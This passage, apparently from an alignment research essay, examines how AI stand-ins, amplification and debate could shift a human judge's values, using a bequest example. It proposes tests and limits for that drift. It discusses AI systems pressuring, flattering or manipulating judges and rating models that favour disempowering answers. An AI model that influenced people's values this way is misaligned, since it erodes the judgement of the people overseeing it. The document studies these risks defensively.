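These are the model's values, not a judge's, but the result suggests how a stand-in might fail to learn from the woman. If the answers in her 400 pairs differ mainly in clarity or politeness, the stand-in learns what prose she likes, but its treatment of closeness doesn't change. The developers would need pairs in which one answer favours neighbours and the other doesn't.

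A leaning might also grow if each new stand-in learns from the verdicts of the previous one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested for this effect by planting traits such as superstitious optimism, flattery and contempt for humanity in language models. They then trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. When each model started afresh and only imitated its predecessor, the trait usually stayed about the same or faded. It grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials that used free-form documents. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one set-up, the superstitious optimism grew when the experimenters planted it with 24 examples, but disappeared within six rounds when they used 26. Where traits did grow, the writing tended to become incoherent, and one optimistic model eventually produced almost nothing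 but lucky emojis.

Growth was reliable in one kind of training, where each round continued from the model the last round had produced and trained it to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. Starting each round from the original model instead mostly prevented the growth.

The findings are evidence against the idea that a small bias in a model always adds up over many rounds, as it did in the turning-arrow example. They suggest that developers should avoid repeatedly updating one stand-in on its own preferences.

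Fading is less comforting in a stand-in than in a model with an unpleasant trait. Developers also have to plant the woman's attachment to her hospice in a model with other leanings, perhaps with only a few examples. If the attachment faded from one stand-in to the next, the later ones would return to the model's usual judgments about charity. With enough data, planted traits lasted for at least 20 rounds, so the danger probably depends a great deal on how many of the woman's own verdicts the developers collect. But a stable stand-in also preserves its mistakes, so one that undervalued closeness in the first round could undervalue it just as much in the twentieth.

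### Subtracting the stand-in's bias

If developers can measure how a stand-in differs from the judge, they can try to correct for the difference. Suppose 10,000 pairs each contain one answer that favours the hospice and one that favours the charity, and the stand-in picks the charity's answer in 80% of them. The woman judges 200 of the pairs, chosen at random, and picks the charity's answer in 50%. The stand-in picks it in 79% of the same 200, so its estimated bias is 29 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives an estimate that she would pick the charity's answer in 51% of all 10,000 pairs.

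Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the quantity that training minimises. In simplified notation, their debiased preference optimisation uses

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π, AI label) − (1/n) Σ *w* [ℓ(π, AI label) − ℓ(π, human label)]

Here π is the AI in training, and ℓ is its loss on one pair, which is small when π favours the answer labelled as better. The first sum covers the N pairs that only the stand-in has labelled. The second covers the n pairs that both the human and the stand-in have labelled, and it is zero if they always agree. The weight *w* accounts for differences between the two sets. A kind of pair that is twice as common in the first set as in the second counts double in the correction.

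The mathematical guarantee assumes that human choices follow the scoring rule given earlier, and that the AI is flexible enough to represent the best policy but not so flexible that it fits noise. It also assumes that the pairs with human labels cover the kinds of answers in the larger set, so that no weight becomes enormous. The number of human labels required depends on how often the stand-in and the human disagree. If they disagree at rate ν, the part of the error that comes from the n human labels shrinks in proportion to √(ν/n). By this measure, 200 human labels with a stand-in that disagrees 4% of the time are as good as 5,000 human labels without one.

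In the main tests, Xia and colleagues took existing preference labels, reversed 40% of them at random to represent AI labels, and restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. On a summarising task, a model trained on the mixture beat the reference summaries 65% of the time. The correction raised this to 79%, close to the 80% achieved with all the correct labels. But random reversals don't favour one kind of answer, whereas a stand-in that undervalues closeness errs in a consistent direction. A further test came closer to the errors of a real stand-in by using a weak model as the AI judge, although a stronger model took the place of the human. The two models agreed on only 62% of pairs, and the correction improved the win rate from 72% to 79%, compared with 84% for training on the stronger model's labels alone.

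### Labels for judgements nobody has made

The formula treats the human label as the truth. If the woman's labels are her immediate answers, the formula pulls the AI towards those answers. A stand-in that correctly predicted she would settle on £20,000 after thinking for a few days would count as biased, because she said £70,000 when the developers asked.

Developers could collect better labels by giving her the accounts, a quiet room and several days for each of, say, fifty questions. The correction would then estimate how far the stand-in's predicted reflection departs from her actual reflection. Wali and Tayyab suggest something similar for simulated opinion polls, which is to hold a small deliberative poll first and use it to scale down the predictions of a model that exaggerates how far people's opinions shift. If a model predicts shifts in the wrong direction on questions of identity,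 they say nobody should use it.

This could work well for questions that the woman can think through in a few days. Amplification and debate are mainly for questions that she can't, and those have no human labels, so calculating the weight *w* would involve dividing by zero. More labels on easier questions don't solve this unless the stand-in makes the same kinds of mistakes on the hard ones. That is plausible for a general tendency to undervalue closeness, which should affect its judgments about a £50 gift as well as a bequest. It is less plausible for a concern that she would discover only while working through a hard question, because her earlier answers wouldn't reveal that the stand-in lacked it.

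How she arrived at the labels also matters. If she reflected with help from the AI in training, the labels come from the later judge, H₁. After the weeks of pressure, the correction would count it as an error if a stand-in still predicted £70,000.

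## Tests that could detect drift

Developers can't tell from the woman's later verdicts alone that she used to think differently. They need a record of her verdicts from before the AI helped her, and a way to find out why her answers have changed since. Five tests could help. Researchers have tried versions of most of them on language models, simulated reasoners or people in unrelated experiments, but apparently nobody has used one to follow a human judge through many rounds of amplification or debate.

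### Asking the same questions again

The most direct test uses anchor questions, which the original judge answers before training and which developers keep out of the training data. After each round, the developers ask the AI what the judge would conclude about each question, and compare its verdicts with her original answers. Some would differ even if nothing important had changed, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. So the judge also answers the questions a second time before training begins. One possible measure of drift after *n* rounds is then

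D(*n*) = (share of anchor questions on which the round-*n* verdict differs from her first answer) − (share on which her second answer differs from her first)

This counts any change beyond her ordinary inconsistency, whether or not the change is legitimate.

Developers can ask the living judge the same questions. If she still gives her original answers but the AI doesn't, distillation or a stand-in model probably caused the difference. If her answers have changed in the same way as the AI's, she has changed too.

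*Value Drifts* describes a test of this kind on language models. The experimenters put their 550 questions to each model at intervals during training, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Their "drift magnitude" is the average probability of a stance at the end of a training phase minus its probability at the start. "Drift time" is the fraction of the phase that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. Developers could use it to decide which rounds to examine. But each average covers fifty questions on a topic, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If an AI began to favour the hospice in one case and the charity in another, the average could stay the same, although D(*n*) would register both changes.

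Two training runs can also differ by chance. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore repeats each of five training procedures with two more random seeds and reports how much the results vary. Developers would need a similar check before blaming a changed verdict on amplification or debate.

The kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues shows how to retest people. They shuffled the order of the facts and swapped which patient appeared on the left, so that participants wouldn't answer from memory. Since participants were less consistent on harder comparisons, developers should measure retest consistency separately for easy and hard questions.

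They also have to use the rate at which a judge's two answers to the same question differ, because that is the rate D(*n*) subtracts. The 6–20% that Keswani and colleagues report is how often people departed from their own usual answer. Two answers differ more often than that, because either may be the unusual one. If 10% of a judge's answers depart from her usual view at random, two of her answers will differ 18% of the time.

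A retest after a week is a poor guide to how much a judge would have changed over a year without any AI. In the kidney experiment, models fitted to one session tended to become less accurate over later sessions for the least stable participants. A comparison group that never works with the AI would show how much change to expect over the same period. Hewitt and colleagues had a similar group, whose members talked to an AI about travel, and the comparison affected one of their conclusions. People's opinions on policy became significantly more spread out after they discussed it with an AI, but the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

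### One point a round

Suppose a judge answers 400 anchor questions and changes 40 of her answers (10%) on retest. After fifteen rounds, the AI's verdicts differ from her original answers on 100 questions (25%). This is 15 percentage points above her own retest rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 20 points.

Suppose the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's original answers, beyond what noise would produce, grew by one point each round. A developer who compares only the last two rounds will find that about 11% of the verdicts differ, when noise alone would produce 10%. With 400 questions, the sampling error of that excess is about two points, so he can't tell it from chance. The same happens in every round, so he never detects the drift. If he compared each round with the judge's original answers instead, he should have a statistically significant result by about the fifth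 round. By the fifteenth, the excess would be more than five times its sampling error.

Fifteen points probably understates the change. If each question has two possible answers and the AI's verdicts are as noisy as the judge's, a 15-point excess means the two hold different settled views on about 19% of the questions, because random slips hide some real differences. If the AI's verdicts contain no noise, the figure is about 22%, because the subtraction then allows for noise in two sets of answers when only one has any.

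The total can also hide a change in a single concern. If closeness matters to only 20 of the 400 questions, an AI that reversed its verdict on all 20 would add at most five points to the total. Developers who suspect that a particular concern is at risk should include many questions about it and count them separately.

A deeper limitation of anchor questions is that the original judge had to be able to answer them. An AI might match her views on these questions but depart from them on harder ones. This becomes more likely if developers adjust the training until the AI passes the test, because it may learn her old answers without learning the concerns behind them. Hewitt and colleagues similarly don't recommend training models to do well on their benchmark.

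### Explaining the changes to someone new

The 100 changed verdicts could include corrected mistakes, second thoughts and the results of pressure. Ideally, the original judge would hear the reasons for each change and say whether she accepted it. In the comments on Armstrong's post about his imaginary successors, a reader called Carinthium proposed simulating an argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7. If Armstrong 1 is convinced, Armstrong 7's values count as his extrapolated values. If only Armstrong 4 can convince him, the extrapolation should stop there.

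Another reader, Viliam_Bur, asked whether this included convincing him by hypnosis, brainwashing or clever manipulation. Carinthium ruled out any method that the other party would consider unfair if he knew all the facts, and added that the system should correct factual errors on both sides. A third reader, khafra, pointed out that someone would have to decide which facts are morally relevant, which is much of what the extrapolation was supposed to find out.

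Nobody can simulate the original judge well enough to hold this argument, so developers would need substitutes. Before training, they could recruit a panel of judges and randomly choose some to have no contact with the AI. The two groups should start with similar values on average. After training, the developers would show the unexposed judges the changed verdicts and the reasons for them, with a fixed time to read and ask questions. If these judges often rejected the changes, that would suggest drift. However, the results would describe the panel, not any individual judge. Someone whose mother never needed a hospice might accept a change that the woman with the bequest would have refused.

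Frequent acceptance is also hard to interpret, because a skilled AI can persuade people to accept weak positions. The test therefore needs a control for persuasion. Developers could take anchor questions on which the AI's verdict has not changed, reverse the verdict, and have the same AI argue for the reversal at the same length and with equal skill. If the unexposed judges accept 70% of the real changes and 50% of the arbitrary reversals, only the 20-point gap suggests that acceptance follows the merits. With 100 verdicts of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 33 points.

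Even the gap may make the AI look better than it is. Its verdicts probably changed mostly on close questions, where people are easier to persuade. Few people would agree to break a promise to a dying friend, however well the AI argued for it, so a fair comparison needs arbitrary changes on equally close questions. For the bequest, the AI could try to persuade half of the unexposed judges to choose £20,000 and the other half to choose £95,000.

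The way training selects changes is harder to correct for. In debate, a change survives if it persuades judges, so the changes that training produces may be easier to argue for than arbitrary ones without being any better. Giving both sides equally skilled advocates doesn't remove this advantage.

The travel conversations in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment controlled for the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. That alone might have changed people's opinions, because half of the twelve topics were about chatbots. No group heard an AI argue for arbitrary positions, and the persuasion control described here is only a proposal.

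### Predicting where reflection will lead

A further test checks the AI's extrapolation against a judgement that the judge reaches without its help. The AI predicts what she will conclude, and the developers keep the prediction from her. She then has several days to decide, with the relevant documents and perhaps a human adviser. If the AI predicted £20,000 and she settles on £22,000, it has probably learned something about how she thinks. If she settles on £65,000, either the AI is wrong about her or she needed more time. The AI's predictions should also be more accurate than a guess that she will repeat her first answer.

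*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to predict people's slow judgements from their fast ones. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements, some on rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and others on whether a politician's statement was true. For the estimates, people gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute and again during the three minutes after that. For the political statements, they had longer and could search the web.

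The researchers scored each prediction by its squared distance from the person's final probability. On the estimates, always guessing 50% gave an average error of 0.138, and the best method reduced this to 0.098. But that method didn't use any information about who was answering, so it couldn't capture differences between individuals. Another method used the correct answers and predicted that everyone would give them with complete confidence. Its error was 0.216, worse than always guessing 50%, because people are often unsure or wrong. An AI can therefore be very good at finding the right answer but poor at predicting what a particular person will conclude.

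Evans and colleagues consider their data unsuitable for further tests because they couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise, and the slow answers were too similar to the fast ones. They recommend collecting more answers from each person, asking questions that need more thought, and including tasks that aren't only about facts. They had tried asking researchers how useful various papers were for their own work, which is closer to a question of value, but too few people took part. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares its task to the early rounds of distillation, when the judge has had only a little help.

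Wali and Tayyab tested models against voters who had deliberated, and the models did poorly, as described earlier. They warn against relying on a model's average performance. GPT-5.1 predicted changes in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 policy questions (26%), but on 4 of the 5 questions about the opposing party. A developer who looked only at the overall average could miss a failure on the questions where people's identities matter most. With only five such questions, though, the difference between the two rates is weak evidence by itself.

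This test can't cover conclusions that the judge would never reach without the AI. If she reflects with the AI's help instead, an accurate prediction may show only that the AI can predict how it will influence her.

### The same facts in another order

A commenter called seed raised a worry like Velleman's under Armstrong's post. An AI that tells a person more about the world has to decide what to tell her and in what order. She might come to care more about others if it tells her a hundred heartwarming stories, or less if the stories are about cruelty.

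To test for this, developers repeat the extrapolation with the same information in a different order. A human judge can't forget the first version before she hears the second, so developers would have to use a stand-in model or randomly assign similar judges to different orders. The order hardly matters if the hospice's share always falls between £18,000 and £22,000, but if it varies from £5,000 to £60,000, no single figure can count as her considered judgement.

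In an additional experiment, Wali and Tayyab changed the order of the prompt they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the briefing came before the description of the voter, as it normally did, the simulated voters moved in the wrong direction on 40% of the questions about the opposing party. When the description came first, they moved in the right direction on all of these questions, although the shifts were still more than five times too large. The voters and the briefing were the same, so part of the predicted change of mind came from the order of the prompt.

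Some variation may occur even without a change of order. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) simulated reasoners who adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases to fit each other. In the paper's example, a reasoner starts with the judgements that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and that a bystander must not push someone in front of the trolley to save the five. The simple principle that you must let five die if saving them requires killing someone fits two of these judgements but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley.

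The program scores each combination of judgements and principles by

Z = 0.55 × fit + 0.35 × simplicity and scope + 0.10 × faithfulness to the starting judgements

With these weights, the reasoner adopts the principle and gives up the judgement about diverting the trolley. When two adjustments have equal scores, the program chooses between them at random. Of the 13,621 starting points from which the process reached a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) each led to only one equilibrium. Each of the rest could lead to more than one, even with the same starting judgements and available arguments.

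These reasoners had only seven sentences to consider, and Freivogel expects realistic cases to produce more variety. So if a judge's result varies between runs, that doesn't prove the AI is manipulating her, since her own values may not settle the question. A result that stays the same may only reflect a bias present in every run.

### Judges who begin far apart

Developers can also run the same extrapolation process on judges with very different views and see whether the initial differences survive. Suppose pairs of judges who began £40,000 apart on the hospice's share end £10,000 apart, and pairs who began £8,000 apart end £2,000 apart. A quarter of the initial difference remains in each case, so a judge's final view still depends partly on her initial one. If both kinds of pair ended £2,000 apart, the initial view would hardly matter.

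Some convergence is legitimate, since judges who wrongly believed the ward would close should move towards those who knew it wouldn't. Developers could allow for this by showing everyone the accounts before recording their starting figures.

Freivogel's simulations show how much convergence can occur without AI. In 30 sets of randomly generated arguments, a median of 870 different starting points reached only 22 different equilibria. The starting point still mattered, because among 2,444 pairs of different starting points that each led to a single equilibrium, only 648 pairs (27%) reached the same one. Reasoners who began with similar judgements also tended to end with similar ones. The share of pairs whose judgements could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

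Making a judge's views simpler and more consistent may therefore be enough to move them closer to other people's. How far they move in the simulation presumably depends on the weights, and faithfulness to the starting judgements counts for only a tenth of the score. Freivogel chose the weights by searching for values that let the process reach full equilibria, not by observing how people reason.

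For a real extrapolation, a small set of attractors would still be a reason to repeat the test with a different AI.

### Combining the results

None of these tests on its own can distinguish drift from legitimate change, because both can produce the same result. The woman's answer changes whether she has read the accounts or given in to weeks of pressure. Unexposed judges may accept a verdict because it is right or because the AI is persuasive. Judges may converge because they have learned the same facts or because the same AI has worn them down.

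Together, the tests can make some explanations much less likely. Pressure is a poor explanation for a change in the woman's verdict if unexposed judges accept the change far more often than they accept arbitrary changes, the order of the information makes no difference, and other people like her reach the same view after a few days with the accounts. Drift is much more likely if unexposed judges accept the change no more often than an arbitrary one, the result depends on the order of the information, and people left to reflect on their own stay close to £70,000.

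Tests would differ in how well they detect an AI that consistently undervalues closeness. It would produce the same figure in every order, and it might persuade unexposed judges by repeating the arguments that worked in training. Comparing its predictions with what people conclude without its help would be the most likely way to catch it.

Developers should decide in advance which combination of results would make them stop and investigate. If each of the five tests had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would raise a false alarm about 23% of the time. A developer who wanted to continue could then dismiss any alarm as chance.

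Conclusions that take a long time to understand are the hardest cases for these tests. Suppose the woman has lost her contempt for the charity's patients after a year of letters. Unexposed people who share her old prejudice would probably reject her new verdict after an afternoon's explanation, and might not reach it on their own in a week. Developers relying on the tests could therefore mistake the letters' effect for that of weeks of pressure, unless they also read the letters and found out whether she had agreed to the correspondence.

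## Measures that could prevent or limit drift

Tests can only detect drift once it has begun. To prevent it, developers have to decide which of the judge's views the AI should follow as the judge changes. They could have the AI follow the judge's original views, let it follow the current ones, or allow the judge's views to change only in certain ways. Each option has drawbacks, and there is almost no evidence on how any of them would work in amplification or debate.

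### Eight ways to choose a self

Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. An AI trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. The original Alice might be horrified by this outcome, even though the final Alice is happy with it.

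The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose scores count:

| Rule | Whose scores the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as she is at each step | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person as she was at the start | The AI ignores good reasons to change her mind |
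| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI must leave her development as it would have been | Doing nothing is often the only option |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick forms of influence still work, and the AI is less capable |
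| Privileged | One version of her that developers choose, such as an idealised self | The choice is a moral judgement, and the AI may still push her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing is often the only option |

Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human ratings resembles the final rule, because people rate a chatbot's answers after reading them. Debate resembles it in the same way, since the judge gives her verdict after hearing the arguments.

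Stopping the AI from planning ahead is not enough to prevent drift. The paper proves that, in a simple case where a person has two possible selves and cannot change back, the real-time rule rewards influence over a long enough horizon if the influenced self would give higher scores on average. But a system that looks only one step ahead will always pick clickbait, because clickbait attracts attention now and reduces trust in the feed only later. An AI trained on one debate at a time could learn to flatter the judge for the same reason.

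ParetoUD is the most cautious rule. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every state of mind θ that the person could reach

where EU_θ is the total score that a person in state θ would expect to give. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other policy improves on for one version of the person without harming another. Suppose each version of the woman scores only how the money is divided. Once she sees the accounts, she leaves the hospice £20,000. The original woman, who believes the ward will close, scores this worse than £70,000, so the AI would have to keep the accounts to itself.

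Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so following the rule would often mean doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that if no other option passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

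### Keeping the original judge

The simplest safeguard is to keep a reference that the AI can't influence. Developers could record the woman's answers and reasons before training, or fit a stand-in model to them and never update it. They could also use a panel of unexposed judges, like the one in the tests for drift. Any of these would protect against slow drift over many rounds.

It also preserves her mistakes. An AI faithful to her first answer would send the hospice £50,000 more than the ward needs. Periodic retraining may not help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that if an AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one whenever developers check what he wants.

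A fixed reference also doesn't guarantee that the person stays the same. In an example the paper adapts from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although this wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become one. He then finds that he dislikes being a poet, but the AI keeps him writing poetry because it counts only the initial Derek's scores.

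References also go out of date. *Who Drifted* (2026) presents a method for telling whether a change in test results comes from the AI system or from the model judging it, using human labels that developers freeze in advance. If the standard itself changes, the method still shows that the judge disagrees with the labels, but this is weaker evidence that the judge has drifted. The woman's recorded answers about "her hospice" would go out of date in this way after the hospice merged with a national organisation.

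An outdated reference could even hold the woman back, if she uses an assistant that relies on it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values V adapt to changing circumstances E, while an assistant pulls them towards M, its picture of what they used to value. Without the model's terms for other people's influence and for random exploration, the equations are

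V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the person adapts, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her. If circumstances change at a constant speed v, her values eventually trail them by v(1 + α/λ)/w. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the assistant triples the gap. If it updated its picture completely at every step (λ = 1), the gap would be only 20% larger than without the assistant.

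Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a more adaptive approach may be preferable. However, they assume in their model that people do best when their values fit their surroundings, and they don't claim that fitting in is morally right. If everyone else in the woman's town stopped caring about their neighbours, she might have good reason not to follow.

### Asking people again

Developers can keep the AI up to date by collecting fresh human judgements every round. This mainly addresses errors in stand-in models. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes such a routine for a model that checks the explanations shown with recommendations. Every week, human raters label about 300 explanations, with extra ones for newer titles, where drift is most likely. The developers then check whether the model agrees with the majority about as often as individual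 raters do, which it did throughout a large online trial.

The raters scored quality, and the acceptable range widens when they disagree. That is fair to a model facing hard cases, but it leaves the most room to drift on contested questions of value. If raters disagreed about closeness, a stand-in could drift far on that question without triggering an alarm.

The people giving fresh judgements may also have changed. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* suggests that seeing different AI-generated ideas may have changed the standard raters applied to the human idea, though the experiment couldn't establish this. It recommends against treating a single set of ratings as fixed. But if the developers ask the woman again after the weeks of pressure, she says £20,000, and the fresh data match the drifted preference. They could ask people who have never worked with the AI, but those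 people can't tell them what this woman now thinks.

### Charging the AI for its influence

Developers can also let the AI influence people but reduce its reward for doing so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated users of a recommender, which is software that chooses what people see in a feed. A model learns from users' past choices how their preferences change, then predicts how a new recommender would change them. The developers compare this prediction with changes they regard as safe.

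The experiment used two references. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was the preferences she would develop if the software picked items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. The AI then maximises

current user's score + ν₁ × initial user's score + ν₂ × score of the user who saw random items

where all three score the same items and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. An item that only the altered user likes therefore earns less than one that all three like.

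Simulated users with certain preferences were easier to predict, and an AI that looked far ahead steered users towards those preferences. Its items scored 7.49 by the users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have had if they had been shown random items. When the AI gave all three equal weight, the first score fell to 5.28, but the other two rose to 6.21 and 4.57. The total rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

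Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the penalised AI trained on the same sum that the experimenters used to compare the systems. The current users' score also fell by 30%, which a company might consider more than the "slight expense" Carroll and colleagues describe. More impressively, the penalty also worked when the AI trained only on the learned model of users, raising the combined score from 3.36 to 15.52. But no real people took part, and the experimenters designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

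A penalty like this is the same whether weeks of pressure or the accounts changed the woman's mind. Suppose each version of her scores a £20,000 bequest to the hospice out of ten. After the pressure, she gives it nine, while the two references, her original self and a version of her who never met the AI, give it two. If she has seen the accounts instead, the scores are the same, because both references still believe the ward will close. Developers could show the references the accounts too, but they can't show them a thought that took her several days to reach.

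Tomašev and colleagues cite Richard Pettigrew's view that people whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. The right weights depend on why the values changed, so weighting alone doesn't solve the problem. If developers simply averaged the woman's first and last figures, the hospice would get £45,000 whatever changed her mind. That is £25,000 more than the ward needs if the accounts changed it, and £25,000 less than she first wanted to give if pressure did.

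### Limits on how far she moves

Developers could cap the number of rounds. If each round might move the woman by £2,000 and they can tolerate a total of £10,000, they would stop after five. This limits accumulated drift but makes the AI less capable. For example, cutting the tree of copies described earlier from ten levels to five would leave 11,111 copies out of about 1.1 billion. A cap also doesn't prevent a large change in a single round.

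Kanwal and Tran limit the change itself. In their framework, an AI may pursue its estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- It doesn't cause too much conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- She endorses what happened when she looks back on it.
- Its influence on her preferences stays within set limits.
- It doesn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
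- When it is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

The weeks of pressure could satisfy most of these. The woman is content afterwards, and the framework uses her final preferences to assess endorsement. She feels less conflict because she has stopped caring about one of the things that conflicted. If the AI told her no falsehoods, her beliefs are as accurate as before. Unless the AI knows it is unsure about her, nearly all the protection has to come from the limits on influence.

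Kanwal and Tran define influence at time *t* as the distance Δ(*t*) between the preferences she would be expected to have with the AI and those she would have under a baseline. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an AI teacher, a human tutor. They require

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ B

δ limits how far she can move from the baseline, because Δ(*t*) measures her whole distance from it, although they describe δ as a limit on the speed of change. A limit on distance is useful against many small steps. If δ corresponds to £10,000 and the baseline stays at £70,000, an AI that lowers her figure by £2,000 an evening has to stop after five evenings.

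The other limit counts a lasting change again at every step, so a legitimate change of £1,000 would use up a budget of £50,000 in fifty steps. Comparing expected preferences can also hide drift. If training were equally likely to move her figure to £40,000 or £100,000, her expected figure would still be £70,000 and the measured influence would be zero.

The framework treats beliefs and preferences separately, so showing her the accounts need not use up the budget, though a year of letters that removed a prejudice probably would. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. They don't say how large the limits should be, and they ran no experiments.

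### Asking for permission

Alternatively, developers could require the AI to get the woman's permission before changing her values, as it would before spending her money. This would apply the standard of accepting a procedure in advance, which allows the accounts and the question about closeness but not the weeks of pressure.

Formal models don't yet represent people's approval of being influenced well. In the 2024 model, people can approve of influence only indirectly, by giving high scores to the actions that cause it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score a change from one state of mind to another.

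Requiring an AI to ask permission before influencing someone only works when the AI recognises that it is about to do so. It offers little protection against an AI that influences people without realising it, by explaining some arguments better than others. Dai identified the same gap in corrigibility.

When a user wants Claude to make a value judgement for them, it can answer directly, refer them back to their own values or ask for their consent. Ordinary training may not teach an AI to ask. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines models that predict people's ratings and help train AI assistants. The researchers generated several answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that the rating model scored highest. The rating model sometimes gave the highest score to an answer that could disempower the user, though it showed no strong preference for such answers overall. Developers would probably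 have to explicitly reward asking for consent.

### Restricting what the judge hears

Developers can reduce persuasion by shortening the debaters' statements, limiting how many debates a judge hears, and fixing when she hears them. A ban on late-evening debates would have removed some of the pressure on the woman. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises the possibility of restricting debaters to calm, factual statements, but notes that people might be better at judging emotional debates.

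Restrictions can also prevent the judge from correcting a misunderstanding. In an informal trial, Irving and Askell had experts debate a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who had only minimal interaction with them. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest expert, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. This problem is more extreme in security amplification, because copies who see only fragments may not know what the question is about.

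A less drastic restriction would let the AIs debate only facts and leave the judge to weigh values. The debaters could argue about what the ward needs and how many patients £1,000 would treat, then leave the woman to decide. This would prevent them from telling her that closeness is favouritism, but also from asking what she meant by closeness, a question that helped her.

Facts can also change people's values, or at least how they apply them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. The charity's debater could greatly change the woman's view by truthfully describing one sick child after another. Deciding which facts matter also depends partly on values, as with whether a garden for visiting families belongs in a debate about what the hospice needs.

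Irving and Askell give the example of a rule that mentions gender, which works only if the model can recognise gender. They cite commercial classifiers that made errors on 1% of white men but up to 34% of black women. So people might agree on the rule and still get an unfair result.

### Using several judges

Using several judges reduces the effect of one person's drift on the result, but does not help against an argument that persuades all of them. Suppose that each judge's figure moves by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of £12,000, and that such an argument also moves every figure £6,000 towards the charity. Averaging nine judges' figures reduces the standard deviation of the random part to £4,000 but leaves the £6,000 shift unchanged.

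Judges can vote, discuss the question or review each other's reasoning. Irving and Askell also mention the Delphi technique, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Irving and Askell don't say which method works best. In the October 2026 debate experiment, combining votes improved accuracy on factual questions, but discussion didn't.

Other judges could give the woman independent help by checking whether the accounts are genuine, whether the AI left out anything important, and whether it pressured her. They can't vote on how much she cares about her hospice, because the result would represent the group's values rather than hers.

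### Waiting, and keeping options open

When extrapolations disagree, the AI can wait instead of choosing between them, as Irving and Askell suggest. They think waiting is usually safe for long-term decisions, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve left or right.

Suppose the extrapolations give the hospice between £10,000 and £35,000. All of them then give it at least £10,000 and the charity at least £65,000. The woman could commit those sums and leave the remaining £25,000 undecided. This makes it less likely that one mistaken extrapolation determines the whole split, and it fits Kanwal and Tran's advice to keep a person's options open.

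But waiting also has consequences. If she dies without a will, the law might give everything to her brother, an outcome that none of the extrapolations produced. If the hospice needs £20,000 by June, postponing its share until July could close the ward. Some of the charity's patients may not live long enough to benefit from a later gift.

Deferral also depends on the extrapolations disagreeing. If they all undervalue closeness, they will agree on the wrong answer and the AI will act on it. Developers can at least save every version of the AI and return to an earlier one when they discover a problem, although this won't undo any changes to the woman's mind.

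### How much change should developers prevent?

Strict limits on influence could prevent beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. People often want their values to change, and they read, travel and ask friends for advice partly because they expect to learn something about what matters. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main benefit of an AI tutor or therapist. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

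Values also change without AI. If every AI-induced change were prevented, advertisers, relatives and her own moods would still influence the woman's values, and she would lose the help of a system that might draw on more knowledge than the advertisers or relatives do.

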